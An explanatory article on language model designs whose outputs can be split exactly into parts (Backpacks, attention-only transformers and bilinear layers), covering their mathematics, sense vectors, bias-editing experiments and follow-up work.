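# Language models with linearly decomposable outputs: Backpacks, attention-only transformers and bilinear layers

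## What does it mean for a language model's output to be linearly decomposable?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, and it is hard to tell directly from a transformer's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) why it ranks one word above another. A model's output is linearly decomposable when a person can split the prediction, or the parameters behind it, into parts that add up exactly to the whole, and then inspect and perhaps change each part separately.

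Three designs offer some version of linear decomposability. The Backpack, which Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Backpack Language Models*, adds up fixed vectors that belong to the words in the text. Attention-only transformers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) study in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, leave out the MLP layers that a transformer normally has alongside its attention layers. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the MLP layers but reduce each one to a product of two linear maps, called a bilinear layer. The models are small. The largest Backpack in the original paper has 170 million parameters. The attention-only transformers have at most two layers, and the bilinear language models that Pearce and colleagues analyze have between 6 and 16, compared with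 96 in GPT-3, from 2020.

### From text to logits

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary, which the Backpack experiments also use, has 50,257 tokens. The model learns a vector for each token, called its embedding, which contains several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

Each position in the text has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After any layer, the residual stream therefore equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

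Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head does two separate things. It computes an attention pattern, which gives the current position and every earlier one a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one. It also multiplies the running vector at each of those positions by a fixed matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results.

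Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feedforward layers, process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the running vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function called the activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. ReLU, the simplest common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Activation functions like this are usually called elementwise nonlinearities because they act on each number separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

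After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

where $\ell_y$ is the logit of token $y$. The exponential has a consequence that matters for everything below: parts that add up in the logits multiply in the unnormalised probabilities. Such parts are log-linear. Suppose one part of a model adds 0.69 to the logit of *she* and nothing to the logit of *he*. Since $e^{0.69}$ is about 2, that part doubles the ratio of *she* to *he*, whatever the other parts contribute. The probabilities themselves do not move by a fixed amount. If those are the only two candidates, doubling the ratio turns an even chance into two in three, but a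 1 percent chance into only about 2 percent.

### Why an ordinary transformer resists exact decomposition

Since layers only ever add to the residual stream, and the unembedding is a linear map, an ordinary transformer already has a decomposition of sorts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, write it as

$$\text{logits} = xW_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} a_h W_U + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} m_l W_U$$

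where $x$ is the embedding of the latest token, $a_h$ and $m_l$ are what each head and each MLP layer adds at that position, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Normalisation aside, this is a true identity for one run of the model on one text. The trouble starts when one asks where the terms come from, or what would happen if one of them changed. What the tenth layer adds is a function of everything the first nine have added, and that function does not respect sums.

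An input to a ReLU neuron makes no fixed contribution to the neuron's output, because its effect depends on the other inputs. If one earlier part of the model feeds the neuron +2 and another feeds it −3, the output is 0, and removing the −3 raises it to 2. But if a third part also feeds the neuron −5 on a different text, removing the −3 leaves the output at 0. A real model has thousands of such neurons in every layer.

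Layer normalisation is a second obstacle. Before each layer, and again before the unembedding, a transformer divides the running vector by its own standard deviation, so every part of the sum affects how much every other part counts. Researchers usually treat the divisor as a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this introduces in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). Over 1,000 passages, they compared each attention head's contribution, as read off the logits, with the change that followed when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector. The average discrepancy was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect. When they replaced normalisation with a fixed scaling and briefly retrained the model, the discrepancy fell to zero. The comparison covers only the direct effect, the part of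 a head's influence that does not pass through later layers.

Disabling part of a model can also have indirect effects, by changing what later parts contribute. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described language models in which disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in individual attention heads, in models including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens of its training data. They give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Replacing its output with an unrelated one lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later parts of the network add 0.3 more than before. The amount of compensation they measured varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

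Edits to the running vector have a similar weakness. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pushed a model's internal activations along a chosen direction. With an empty context, the push biased the model towards answering as if every question were factual, as they expected. After a long conversation about chakras, the same push had the opposite effect. The effect did not reverse after a conversation about consciousness, so the problem is not universal, but nobody could have predicted from the edit alone whether a reversal would occur. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists hypotheses that might explain such failures, several of which could hold at once. For instance, the directions for different features may be entangled, or the geometry of the activations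 may shift from one input to the next.

Hewitt and colleagues designed the Backpack with this problem in mind. In their example, a model tends to favour *he* after the prefix *The CEO believes that*, and the preference flips when *nurse* replaces *CEO*. The bias evidently comes from the word, so a fix should apply to the word itself and work in every sentence that contains it. An ordinary transformer does have one fixed vector for *CEO*, its embedding, but that vector affects the prediction only through all the later layers.

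### Three meanings of "linear"

The word "linear" turns up in descriptions of all three designs, and it refers to a different fact each time.

In a Backpack, the logits are a weighted sum of fixed vectors. The model learns several sense vectors for each token (16 in most of the experiments), and its output vector is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far. A given sense vector changes the logits in the same direction in every text, and only the size of the change, set by a non-negative weight, varies. Somebody who edits a sense vector of *CEO* therefore knows in advance which tokens will gain and which will lose, relative to the unedited model, wherever the word occurs. The decomposition doesn't explain the weights, called contextualization weights, which come from a non-linear network that processes the whole text. In the 170-million-parameter Backpack, that network is a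 124-million-parameter transformer, so most of the model is left unexplained. Editing a sense vector doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the text, so the edit's effect on the next-token logits can be calculated exactly. But if the edited model then generates a different word, the text changes, and so do the weights for later predictions.

The logits of an attention-only transformer are a sum of paths once the attention patterns are given. To explain this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every head's pattern, then running it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. Because the model has no MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and multiplying out the matrices gives a sum with one term for each route from an input token to the output. With the patterns frozen, this sum is exact apart from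 layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues set aside and which adds a scaling factor that varies with the text. The more important limitation is that the model normally computes its patterns from the text with a softmax. From the second layer on, the patterns also depend on the outputs of earlier heads, so removing an early head can change where a later one attends. This dependence on earlier heads disappears in a single-layer model, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that one layer of self-attention is already a Backpack.

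A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of the running vector together, number by number, so it is quadratic in its input, and doubling the input quadruples the output. It is tractable because every output is a sum over pairs of input coordinates, with a fixed coefficient for each pair. A three-way table of these coefficients (a third-order tensor) describes the layer completely, and linear algebra applies to the table even though the layer is quadratic. No finite table of this kind exists for a ReLU layer. The effect of changing one coordinate still depends on context. If an output equals $3x_1x_2$, then raising $x_1$ by one adds $3x_2$, which is large in some texts and zero in others, but the coefficient 3 is the same in all of them.

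The decomposition is exact only for one layer. It does not cover the attention patterns or normalisation around that layer, and it does not by itself split a deep network's logits into parts. The analysis also requires a choice of output directions. In a shallow model, the unembedding provides a natural direction for each possible answer. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues take the directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. These autoencoders depend on a dataset, so the analysis no longer rests on the weights alone. The algebra also does not guarantee that each part has a single meaning.

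### Generalized additive models, and why a Backpack is not one

Statisticians were building models out of readable sums long before transformers existed. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed the generalized additive model, or GAM, in 1986. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give its form as

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

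where $f_0$ is a constant and every other term is a smooth curve, fitted to the data, that depends on one input only. A final fixed function, which can be a softmax, turns the sum into a prediction. A GAM of hospital risk might have one curve for age and one for blood pressure, and a doctor can read the age curve without knowing the patient's blood pressure.

For text, the natural inputs are words at positions, so a GAM would have to give *not*, as the third word, the same contribution whatever the other words were. A Backpack also computes something separately for each word and adds up the results, but it multiplies each term by a weight that depends on the entire text, so it is not a GAM. Hewitt and colleagues expect that a model without such weights would be too inexpressive for language. One such model is the continuous bag-of-words version of word2vec, from 2013, which is the most rudimentary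 kind of Backpack and also, in effect, a GAM. It averages the vectors of the surrounding words with equal weights, so its prediction stays the same if those words are shuffled.

Bilinear layers also resemble a statistical model, the extension of GAMs that Yin Lou and colleagues introduced in 2013, which adds terms $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for pairs of inputs. Each output of a bilinear layer is a sum of such terms, each a weighted product of two inputs. However, these inputs are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no obvious meaning, unlike an input such as a patient's age.

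### Designing for interpretability or explaining afterwards

The usual alternative to these designs is post-hoc explanation, which means training whatever model predicts best and interpreting it later. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case against this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explanations of opaque models are likely to perpetuate bad practice and that people should build interpretable models in the first place. A readable model is harder to build for language than for her examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, where the inputs are often few enough for such a model to work well.

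Gao and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by whether the model uses the readable parts in its computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Sense vectors meet this criterion, but a sparse autoencoder fitted to an already trained model does not, because it only approximates the model's activations. The distinction is less sharp in practice. The survey acknowledges that researchers get faithful local explanations of ordinary models by intervening on their internals and measuring the result, but it is difficult to combine many small findings into an account of the whole model.

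In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the design approach at a much larger scale. They trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters in which a layer just before the output makes each logit an exact sum of contributions from individual concepts plus a remainder. On average, it came within about 10 percent of the benchmark scores of comparable open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The transformer underneath that layer is still as opaque as any other, and Madsen and colleagues say that they do not claim to have made the whole model understandable. They also describe how an exact decomposition can mislead. A component labeled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender as well. The decomposition would still correctly predict the effect of turning the component down, but the label would describe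 only part of what the component does. Hewitt and colleagues do not call their own design, Backpacks, inherently interpretable, and they believe that no architecture is.

Backpacks, attention-only transformers and bilinear layers offer a mathematical guarantee about part of the model. The value of that guarantee depends on how much capability is lost and on whether the guarantee makes edits reliable. Models that were transparent by construction have historically been too weak for complex language tasks, and Gao and colleagues note that most of the newer designs have results only at small or moderate scale. Edits are reliable if someone can remove the bias that comes with *CEO*, steer a text towards a topic or replace an outdated fact, and the change holds in every context while the rest of the model works as before.

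## How does a Backpack build a prediction from fixed word vectors?

One half of a Backpack produces the sense vectors and the other produces their weights, and the two halves work separately until the last step. Hewitt and colleagues chose the name because the design resembles a bag-of-words model but is more orderly, since its weights depend on word order.

### From tokens to logits in three steps

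The model first computes a token's sense vectors. It looks up the token's embedding, which has 768 numbers in the 170-million-parameter Backpack, and passes it through a feedforward network that returns 16 vectors of the same length. The whole vocabulary shares this network, which needs only about 46 million parameters. A table with a separate entry for every sense of every token would hold about 618 million numbers, over three times as many as the entire model. The sense vectors depend only on the token, so they can still be stored in such a table after training. Changing the network's parameters would alter the sense vectors of every token at once, so an edit to *nurse* has to overwrite the stored vectors for *nurse*.

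The second step computes the contextualization weights. The embeddings of the text so far go through an ordinary transformer, and one further layer turns the results into weights the way an attention head does. For each sense number $s$, it computes a query vector $q_s$ from the current position and a key vector $k_{sj}$ from every position $j$ up to the current one, takes the dot products and applies a softmax:

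$$\alpha_{sj} = \frac{e^{q_s \cdot k_{sj}}}{\sum_{m} e^{q_s \cdot k_{sm}}}$$

For each sense number, the weights sum to one over the words of the text. A higher weight on sense 10 of *nurse* therefore leaves less for sense 10 of the other words, but does not limit the other 15 senses of *nurse*, so several senses of one word can have high weights at once. The model also cannot set the weight on sense 10 to zero for every word. It can only move the weight to a word whose tenth sense has little effect.

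In the third step, the model multiplies each sense vector by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into logits. For this it uses the same embedding matrix that it used to look up the tokens at the start (the matrix is "tied"). The logit of a candidate token $y$ is

$$\ell_y = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\alpha_{sj}\,\bigl(e_y\cdot C_s(x_j)\bigr)$$

where $C_s(x_j)$ is sense $s$ of the token at position $j$, $K$ is the number of senses, and $e_y$ is the embedding of $y$. The product in brackets is a fixed score. Each sense vector has one such score for every token in the vocabulary, and a person can read the sense by sorting them. A text of 512 tokens, the longest in these experiments, gives a sum of 8,192 terms. No layer normalisation stands between the sum and the logits, so the formula needs none of the approximations that an ordinary transformer requires.

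### Two older models that fit the definition

In the notation above, word2vec's continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) has $K = 1$ and a weight of $1/n$ on each of the $n$ words. CBOW predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, so it does not generate text, but its output has the same form as a Backpack's.

A single attention layer also fits the Backpack form, with each head as a sense number. Multiplying the embeddings by a head's matrix gives the sense vectors, and the attention pattern supplies the weights. The two models differ in how much computation goes into the sense vectors and the weights. A single attention layer computes its pattern directly from the embeddings, while the 170-million-parameter Backpack uses a 12-layer transformer to compute its weights. One can think of a Backpack as a single attention layer with a very elaborate pattern, in which each vector in the sum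 still comes from one word.

A second attention layer would break this form because it would add up vectors that already mix several words. Any non-linear processing after the sum would also break it. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of deep averaging networks, from 2015, which average word vectors and then pass the average through further layers. These networks are not Backpacks because a word's effect on the output depends on the other words in the average.

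### A worked example: *The nurse said*

In an invented example, the text so far is *The nurse said*, and one sense of *nurse* has a score of +2 for *she* and −2 for *he*. If the sense has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 to the logit of *she* and subtracts 1 from the logit of *he*. From this sense alone, the gap between the logits is 2, so the odds of *she* to *he* are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. Halving the sense vector reduces the gap to 1 and the odds to about 2.7 to 1. Removing it makes the odds even.

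The other terms of the sum also affect the prediction. The table shows the probability of *she* in two situations, assuming that *she* and *he* are the only candidates. In the first, the rest of the sum favours neither pronoun. In the second, other clues in the text favour *he* by 20 to 1, and the sense still has a weight of 0.5.

| Sense vector | Odds of *she* to *he* from this sense | Probability of *she*, no other clues | Probability of *she*, other clues favour *he* |
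|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.4 | 88% | 27% |
| Halved | 2.7 | 73% | 12% |
| Removed | 1 | 50% | 5% |

Removing the sense divides the odds by 7.4 in both situations but lowers the probability by 38 percentage points in one and 22 in the other.

The trained model has a sense like this. Sense 10 of *nurse* has a score of +11.6 for *She* and −11.4 for *he*, and sense 10 of *developer* has −15.3 for *She*. These scores are much larger than the invented ones, so even a small weight has a large effect. But the highest listed score in sense 10 of *nurse* is +12.2, for *professional*, so removing the sense to get rid of a gender stereotype also removes its positive contribution to the score of *professional*.

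### What exactly the design guarantees

Suppose someone edits sense $s$ of a word $x$ by adding a vector $\Delta$ to it. For any given text, the logit of each token $y$ then changes by

$$\Delta \ell_y = \Bigl(\sum_{j:\,x_j = x}\alpha_{sj}\Bigr)\,(e_y\cdot\Delta)$$

Only the first factor, the weight, depends on the text. It is the same for every candidate and never negative, so the text can change how strongly a vector favours one candidate over another, but not which one it favours. If the weights could be negative, the same edit might favour *she* in one sentence and *he* in the next.

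The size of the push is also limited. The weights for each sense number sum to one over the text, so the first factor is always between 0 and 1, however often the word occurs. In the example above, removing the sense could change the odds by at most a factor of $e^4$, about 55, in any text, and would not change them at all in a text without the word *nurse*.

The odds between two given tokens always move in a predictable direction, but this guarantee does not extend to the probability of a single token. For example, an edit that adds 1 to the logit of *she* and 3 to the logit of *they* makes *she* more likely relative to *he*, but the probability of *she* may fall because *they* gains more.

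The restriction that makes edits predictable may also limit what a Backpack can express. In *not good*, for instance, the model cannot reverse the sign of a sense of *good*. Gao and colleagues note that adding fixed vectors may be too limiting where senses interact non-linearly. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a weighting network that detects the negation can shift weight to other senses, provided the text contains suitable ones. They add that, with enough linearly independent sense vectors, a sufficiently complex network could use them as a basis for any output it needs. That argument is incomplete, since building an arbitrary vector from a basis usually takes some negative coefficients, which a Backpack doesn't have. Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers, although their largest one roughly matched the perplexity of the transformer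 it contains.

### What the senses learn

Nothing in the training tells the model what each sense should be for. It learns only to predict the next token. Even so, the same sense number often ends up with a similar role across many words. Hewitt and colleagues named these roles after looking at the tokens with the highest scores:

| Sense | Role | Examples of high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Next word piece | *pizza*: cutter, maker; *interest*: rate, groups |
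| 7 | Proper-noun associations | *Apple*: macOS, Siri; *Messi*: Argentina, Barcelona |
| 12 | Relatedness | *tasty*: delicious, culinary; *quickly*: quick, fast |
| 14 | Objects of verbs | *build*: bridges, wall, rapport; *appreciate*: nuance, irony |

Hewitt and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. All tokens share the network that produces the sense vectors, and the weighting network may learn to treat senses with similar roles alike.

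The roles are only tendencies and have many exceptions. Sense 7 of *science* favours *replication*, *citation* and *Hubble*, of which only *Hubble* is a proper noun. Sense 10 carries the gender stereotype in *nurse*, but in *science* it favours *settled*, as in "settled science". A sense vector is also not a dictionary sense. Sense 3 of *interest* covers both *interest rate* and *interest groups*, where the word has different meanings. A list of top tokens shows only a small part of what a sense vector does, because the vector affects the score of every token in the vocabulary.

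Hewitt and colleagues also checked more systematically whether the vectors match human judgments, using four sets of word pairs that people had scored. SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 measure similarity, and RG-65 and WordSim-353 measure relatedness, which is broader (a cup is related to coffee but not similar to it). For each set, they ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors and computed the correlation with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

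| Vectors | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Embeddings of the 124M transformer | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| Embeddings of GPT-J-6B | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, lowest similarity of any sense | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
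| Best specialised method | 0.605 | 0.528 | 0.835 | 0.807 |

Sense 12 beats the embeddings of GPT-J-6B, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, on three of the four sets. This comparison is limited, because a transformer can do much of its processing of word meaning in later layers. Still, the result shows that a Backpack keeps a good deal of lexical knowledge in fixed vectors, where people can find it. The methods designed for this kind of task do better than sense 12 on every set.

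The differences between the Backpack rows fit the senses' roles. Sense 14, which concerns the objects of verbs, does best on verbs and poorly on RG-65. In the "lowest similarity" row, two words count as similar only if they are similar in all 16 senses, and this criterion works best on SimLex-999.

### How many senses a word needs

Hewitt and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Backpack that differed only in the number of senses. Each version trained for 50,000 steps, half the usual number, and had a weighting network with 72.7 million parameters.

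| Senses per token | Total parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3 million | about 38.6 |
| 4 | 75.6 million | 29.3 |
| 16 | 80.5 million | 26.0 |
| 64 | 100.2 million | about 24.1 |

Going from one sense vector per token to four lowers perplexity by more than 9 points and adds only 1.3 million parameters, while going from 16 to 64 lowers it by less than 2 points and adds almost 20 million. The gains suggest that a token's senses differ, since a sense vector that was merely a combination of the others would help little.

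However, each sense has its own weight distribution over the text, so adding senses also adds distributions. A model with 16 senses can weight *nurse* relative to *said* in 16 different ways, instead of the single way available to a model with one sense. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of having more vectors from the benefit of having more distributions.

### A Backpack for Chinese characters

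In English, a token is often a whole word, so it naturally has meanings of its own. Most Chinese words consist of two or more characters, and their meaning does not always follow from the parts. The word for *computer*, 电脑, combines "electricity" and "brain". In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) tested whether the Backpack design still works when every token is a single character.

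"Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models" compares Backpacks of 134 million and 27 million parameters with transformers of 104 million and 18 million. The training data was 14.3 gigabytes of encyclopedia entries, news articles, and questions and answers. Besides perplexity, the paper measures how often each model correctly predicts the missing last word in 4,827 long passages.

| Model | Perplexity | Correct word ranked first | Correct word in top three |
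|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, 134M | 9.18 | 4.16% | 10.6% |
| Transformer, 104M | 8.87 | 4.27% | 10.42% |
| Backpack, 27M | 16.25 | 2.98% | 7.46% |
| Transformer, 18M | 16.66 | 2.44% | 5.51% |

The larger Backpack performs about as well as its transformer counterpart, and the smaller one performs better than its counterpart but has 50 percent more parameters. Perplexity here is per character, so it isn't comparable with the English figures. The Backpacks were less stable to train than the transformers. Their weighted sum isn't normalised, which keeps the decomposition exact but sometimes caused gradients to explode on low-quality data.

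Senses also developed specialised roles in Chinese. Sense 10 mostly completes words. For 进 ("enter"), it favours characters that combine with it to form the words for *march*, *attack* and *make progress*. Sense 12 often captures related meanings. For 天 ("sky" or "day"), it favours *early* and *night*.

To explain how characters form words, Sun and Hewitt proposed that a Backpack weights the characters of a word in roughly constant proportions, whatever the context. If so, the word has a nearly fixed meaning, a blend of its characters' senses. They placed 326 words in simple prompts such as "I think ..." and measured how much each character's share of the weight varied for each sense. Among compound words, the share stayed within 10 percent of its average in about 70 percent of cases and varied by more than 20 percent in only 4 percent. It stayed within 10 percent in 85 percent of cases for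 four-character idioms and 61 percent for foreign loanwords. Exceptions included the word for *lonely*, where 9 of the 16 senses varied by more than 20 percent. Because the prompts were simple, the proportions may shift more in texts that play on one character's meaning.

Averaging the sense vectors of a word's characters captures the word's meaning only moderately well. When Sun and Hewitt did this with the larger Backpack, the similarity scores correlated with human ratings at 0.38 and 0.43 on two test sets, compared with 0.23 and 0.33 for the transformer's embeddings. Word2vec vectors trained on whole words reached 0.56 and 0.63.

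Reading a Backpack's senses one at a time does not always explain its prediction. Given the first three characters of the Chinese idiom 画蛇添足 ("drawing legs on a snake", meaning to spoil something with a needless addition), the model correctly predicted the fourth. No single sense gave that character an unusually high score or was enough to produce the prediction, which came only from the full sum. Although the decomposition was still exact, a person who looked at the top tokens of each sense would not have found the reason for the prediction.

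Sun and Hewitt also tried two kinds of edit. The first was meant to reduce gender bias in words for professions, which they measured by dividing the larger of the probabilities of *he* and *she* by the smaller. In each word, they halved or removed sense 15 of one character, such as 兵 ("arms") in the word for *soldier*.

| Word | Unedited | Sense 15 halved | Sense 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 58.13 | 34.95 | 21.34 |
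| Police | 23.62 | 14.90 | 9.47 |
| Actor | 4.92 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Teacher | 4.69 | 4.13 | 3.65 |

These figures follow the log-linear rule closely. For *soldier*, removing the first half of the sense divides the ratio by 1.66 and removing the second half divides it by 1.64. For *police*, the factors are 1.59 and 1.57. They would not match perfectly, because each ratio is an average over several prompts. The edit still left a ratio of 21 to 1 for *soldier*, so most of the bias, measured in logits, must come from somewhere else. Removing sense 15 from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. Sense 3 had looked like the main source of bias when Sun and Hewitt compared scores for *he* and *she*, but reducing it helped only with *police*. They suspect that the information about gender is spread over several senses.

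The second edit changed the relative contributions of a word's characters. The word for *beach*, 沙滩, begins with the character for "sand". When Sun and Hewitt multiplied that character's contribution by four and kept the word's total contribution constant, the character for "particle" became 1.74 times as likely to follow, "castle" 1.42 times and "sea" 0.62 times. Amplifying the other character had the opposite effect on all three. Neither kind of edit helps with loanwords whose characters stand only for sounds, since those characters have no relevant meaning to adjust.

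### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have built on the design. In their April 2026 survey, Gao and colleagues mention only two follow-ups, the Chinese model and a method for learning edits from examples. Three more recent projects use Backpacks or parts of them, but none trains a Backpack with a billion parameters or more.

Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, turned the published 170-million-parameter model into a system that ranks search results. They looked for senses whose vectors point in opposite directions for pairs such as *he* and *she*, and halved the two most gendered ones. One measure of gender bias in the top ten results fell from 0.064 to 0.053. A standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.334 to 0.325, while a ranker based on GPT-2 scored 0.316. However, their system passes the weighted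 sum through a small non-linear network before it produces a score, so the effect of halving a sense depends on the rest of the sum and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

The largest Backpacks so far seem to be the English models that Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) trained in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, with weighting networks of up to 762 million parameters. They then adapted the models to other languages using translated sentence pairs. They compared model sizes in Indonesian and Swahili, and larger models did better in both. Adapting a Backpack to Chinese worked less well, and on two of three benchmarks the adapted model did worse than one trained only on Chinese. Unlike Sun and Hewitt, they kept a vocabulary made for English, which splits Chinese text into meaningless fragments.

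Cruz and colleagues also tested how much a prediction depends on the whole mixture of senses. When they kept only the highest-weighted sense of each token, the loss on Swahili text rose from 2.98 to 8.77. When they weighted all senses equally, it rose to 10.10, close to the 10.8 of random guessing. Some increase was inevitable because the models had never trained with a single sense, but the result, like the snake idiom, indicates that a Backpack's predictions usually come from many senses together.

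Nearly all strong language models are ordinary transformers, so a way to convert one into a Backpack would be useful. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried this with SmolLM2-360M, a transformer with about 360 million parameters, and the perplexity rose from 25 to between 196 and 357 in their main attempts. They argue that a mixture of a few senses cannot replace the vectors that the original model uses for its predictions. The 32 most important directions captured only 85 percent of the variation in those vectors, and capturing 95 percent took 287. They acknowledge that this is not a proof, since a Backpack adds up senses from every word in the text and can therefore combine far more than 32 vectors.

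Their alternative is to leave the transformer as it is and add a Backpack-like path beside it:

$$\text{logits} = (B + gM)\,W$$

Here $B$ is the frozen model's final vector, $M$ is a weighted sum of sense vectors, $W$ is the frozen output matrix, and $g$ is a single learned number that starts at zero. Perplexity stayed at 25.1. Cruz and Aji then tested whether the senses could identify which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The senses scored 64.95 out of 100, close to the 65.2 from always choosing the dictionary's first meaning. With a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer, the score was slightly lower, and the senses also matched human ratings of word relatedness less well. We can still calculate exactly how editing one of these senses changes the logits, but by Cruz and Aji's measure the added path contributes less than 2 percent. Deleting a sense removes only its share of that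 contribution, and any bias or outdated fact in the frozen transformer remains.

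## What can be read from a transformer made only of attention?

A Backpack's weights remain unexplained because an ordinary transformer computes them. Elhage and colleagues simplified the transformer itself by removing the MLP layers, which they had found much harder to understand than attention. They studied models with zero, one and two attention layers. Most of these models have 12 heads per layer. Each head works with vectors of 64 numbers, while vectors in the residual stream have 768.

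### The two halves of an attention head

A head has four matrices: a query matrix $W_Q$, a key matrix $W_K$, a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$. They only ever act in pairs, so one can multiply them out into two larger matrices, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. If $r_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, written as a column, the head computes

$$\text{score}_{nj} = r_n^\top W_{QK}\, r_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{output}_n = \sum_{j \le n} A_{nj}\, W_{OV}\, r_j$$

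where a softmax turns the scores for position $n$ into the attention weights $A_{nj}$. The first matrix determines where the head looks, and the second determines what it writes once it has looked there.

In the first layer, the residual stream contains only token embeddings, so multiplying by the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding $W_U$ turns the two halves of an attention head into tables with one row and one column per token. The query-key (QK) circuit, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. The output-value (OV) circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, although the head has fewer than 200,000 parameters.

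These tables don't include position. The models add information about position only when they compute queries and keys, so it affects where a head attends but never enters the residual stream. A few heads attend mainly based on position, for example to the previous token.

### Zero layers and one layer

A model with no layers embeds the current token and then unembeds it. Its logits are the entries of $W_U W_E$. Since it sees only one token, it can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. The term $W_U W_E$, called the direct path, also appears in every larger model, where it tends to capture what the other parts miss, such as that *Obama* often follows *Barack*.

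Adding one attention layer gives

$$\ell_y = D(x_n, y) + \sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A^h_{nj}\,V^h(x_j, y)$$

where $x_n$ is the current token, $D$ is the direct-path table and $V^h$ is the OV table of head $h$. This is the Backpack form again, with the direct path as an extra head that always attends to the current token.

Each term in the double sum involves an earlier source token, the current token, and a candidate for the next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens may lie between the source and the current token. One example they found in the tables is *Israel … K → nes*. When the current token is *K* and *Israel* occurred earlier, the head raises the logit of *nes*, which continues the word *Knesset*, the name of Israel's parliament.

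Their example of an error is a head that has learned both *keep … in mind* and *keep … at bay*. To put invented numbers on it, suppose *keep* has an entry of +4 for *mind* and +4 for *bay* in the OV table, and that the head gives *keep* a weight of 0.5 when the current token is *in* and 0.25 when it is *at*. The head then makes these contributions:

| Text so far | Added to the logit of *mind* | Added to the logit of *bay* |
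|---|---|---|
| *keep … in* | +2 | +2 |
| *keep … at* | +1 | +1 |

The head promotes *keep in bay* as much as *keep in mind*. No choice of attention weights and OV entries can raise *mind* only after *in* and *bay* only after *at*, because changing a weight rescales a whole row and changing an OV entry rescales a whole column. The QK half depends on the source and current tokens, and the OV half depends on the source and next tokens, so nothing in the head connects the current token to the next one. The direct path can favour *mind* after *in*, but it does so whether or not *keep* appears in the text. The model could use a second head to separate the two phrases. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors but did not measure how much the errors add to the loss.

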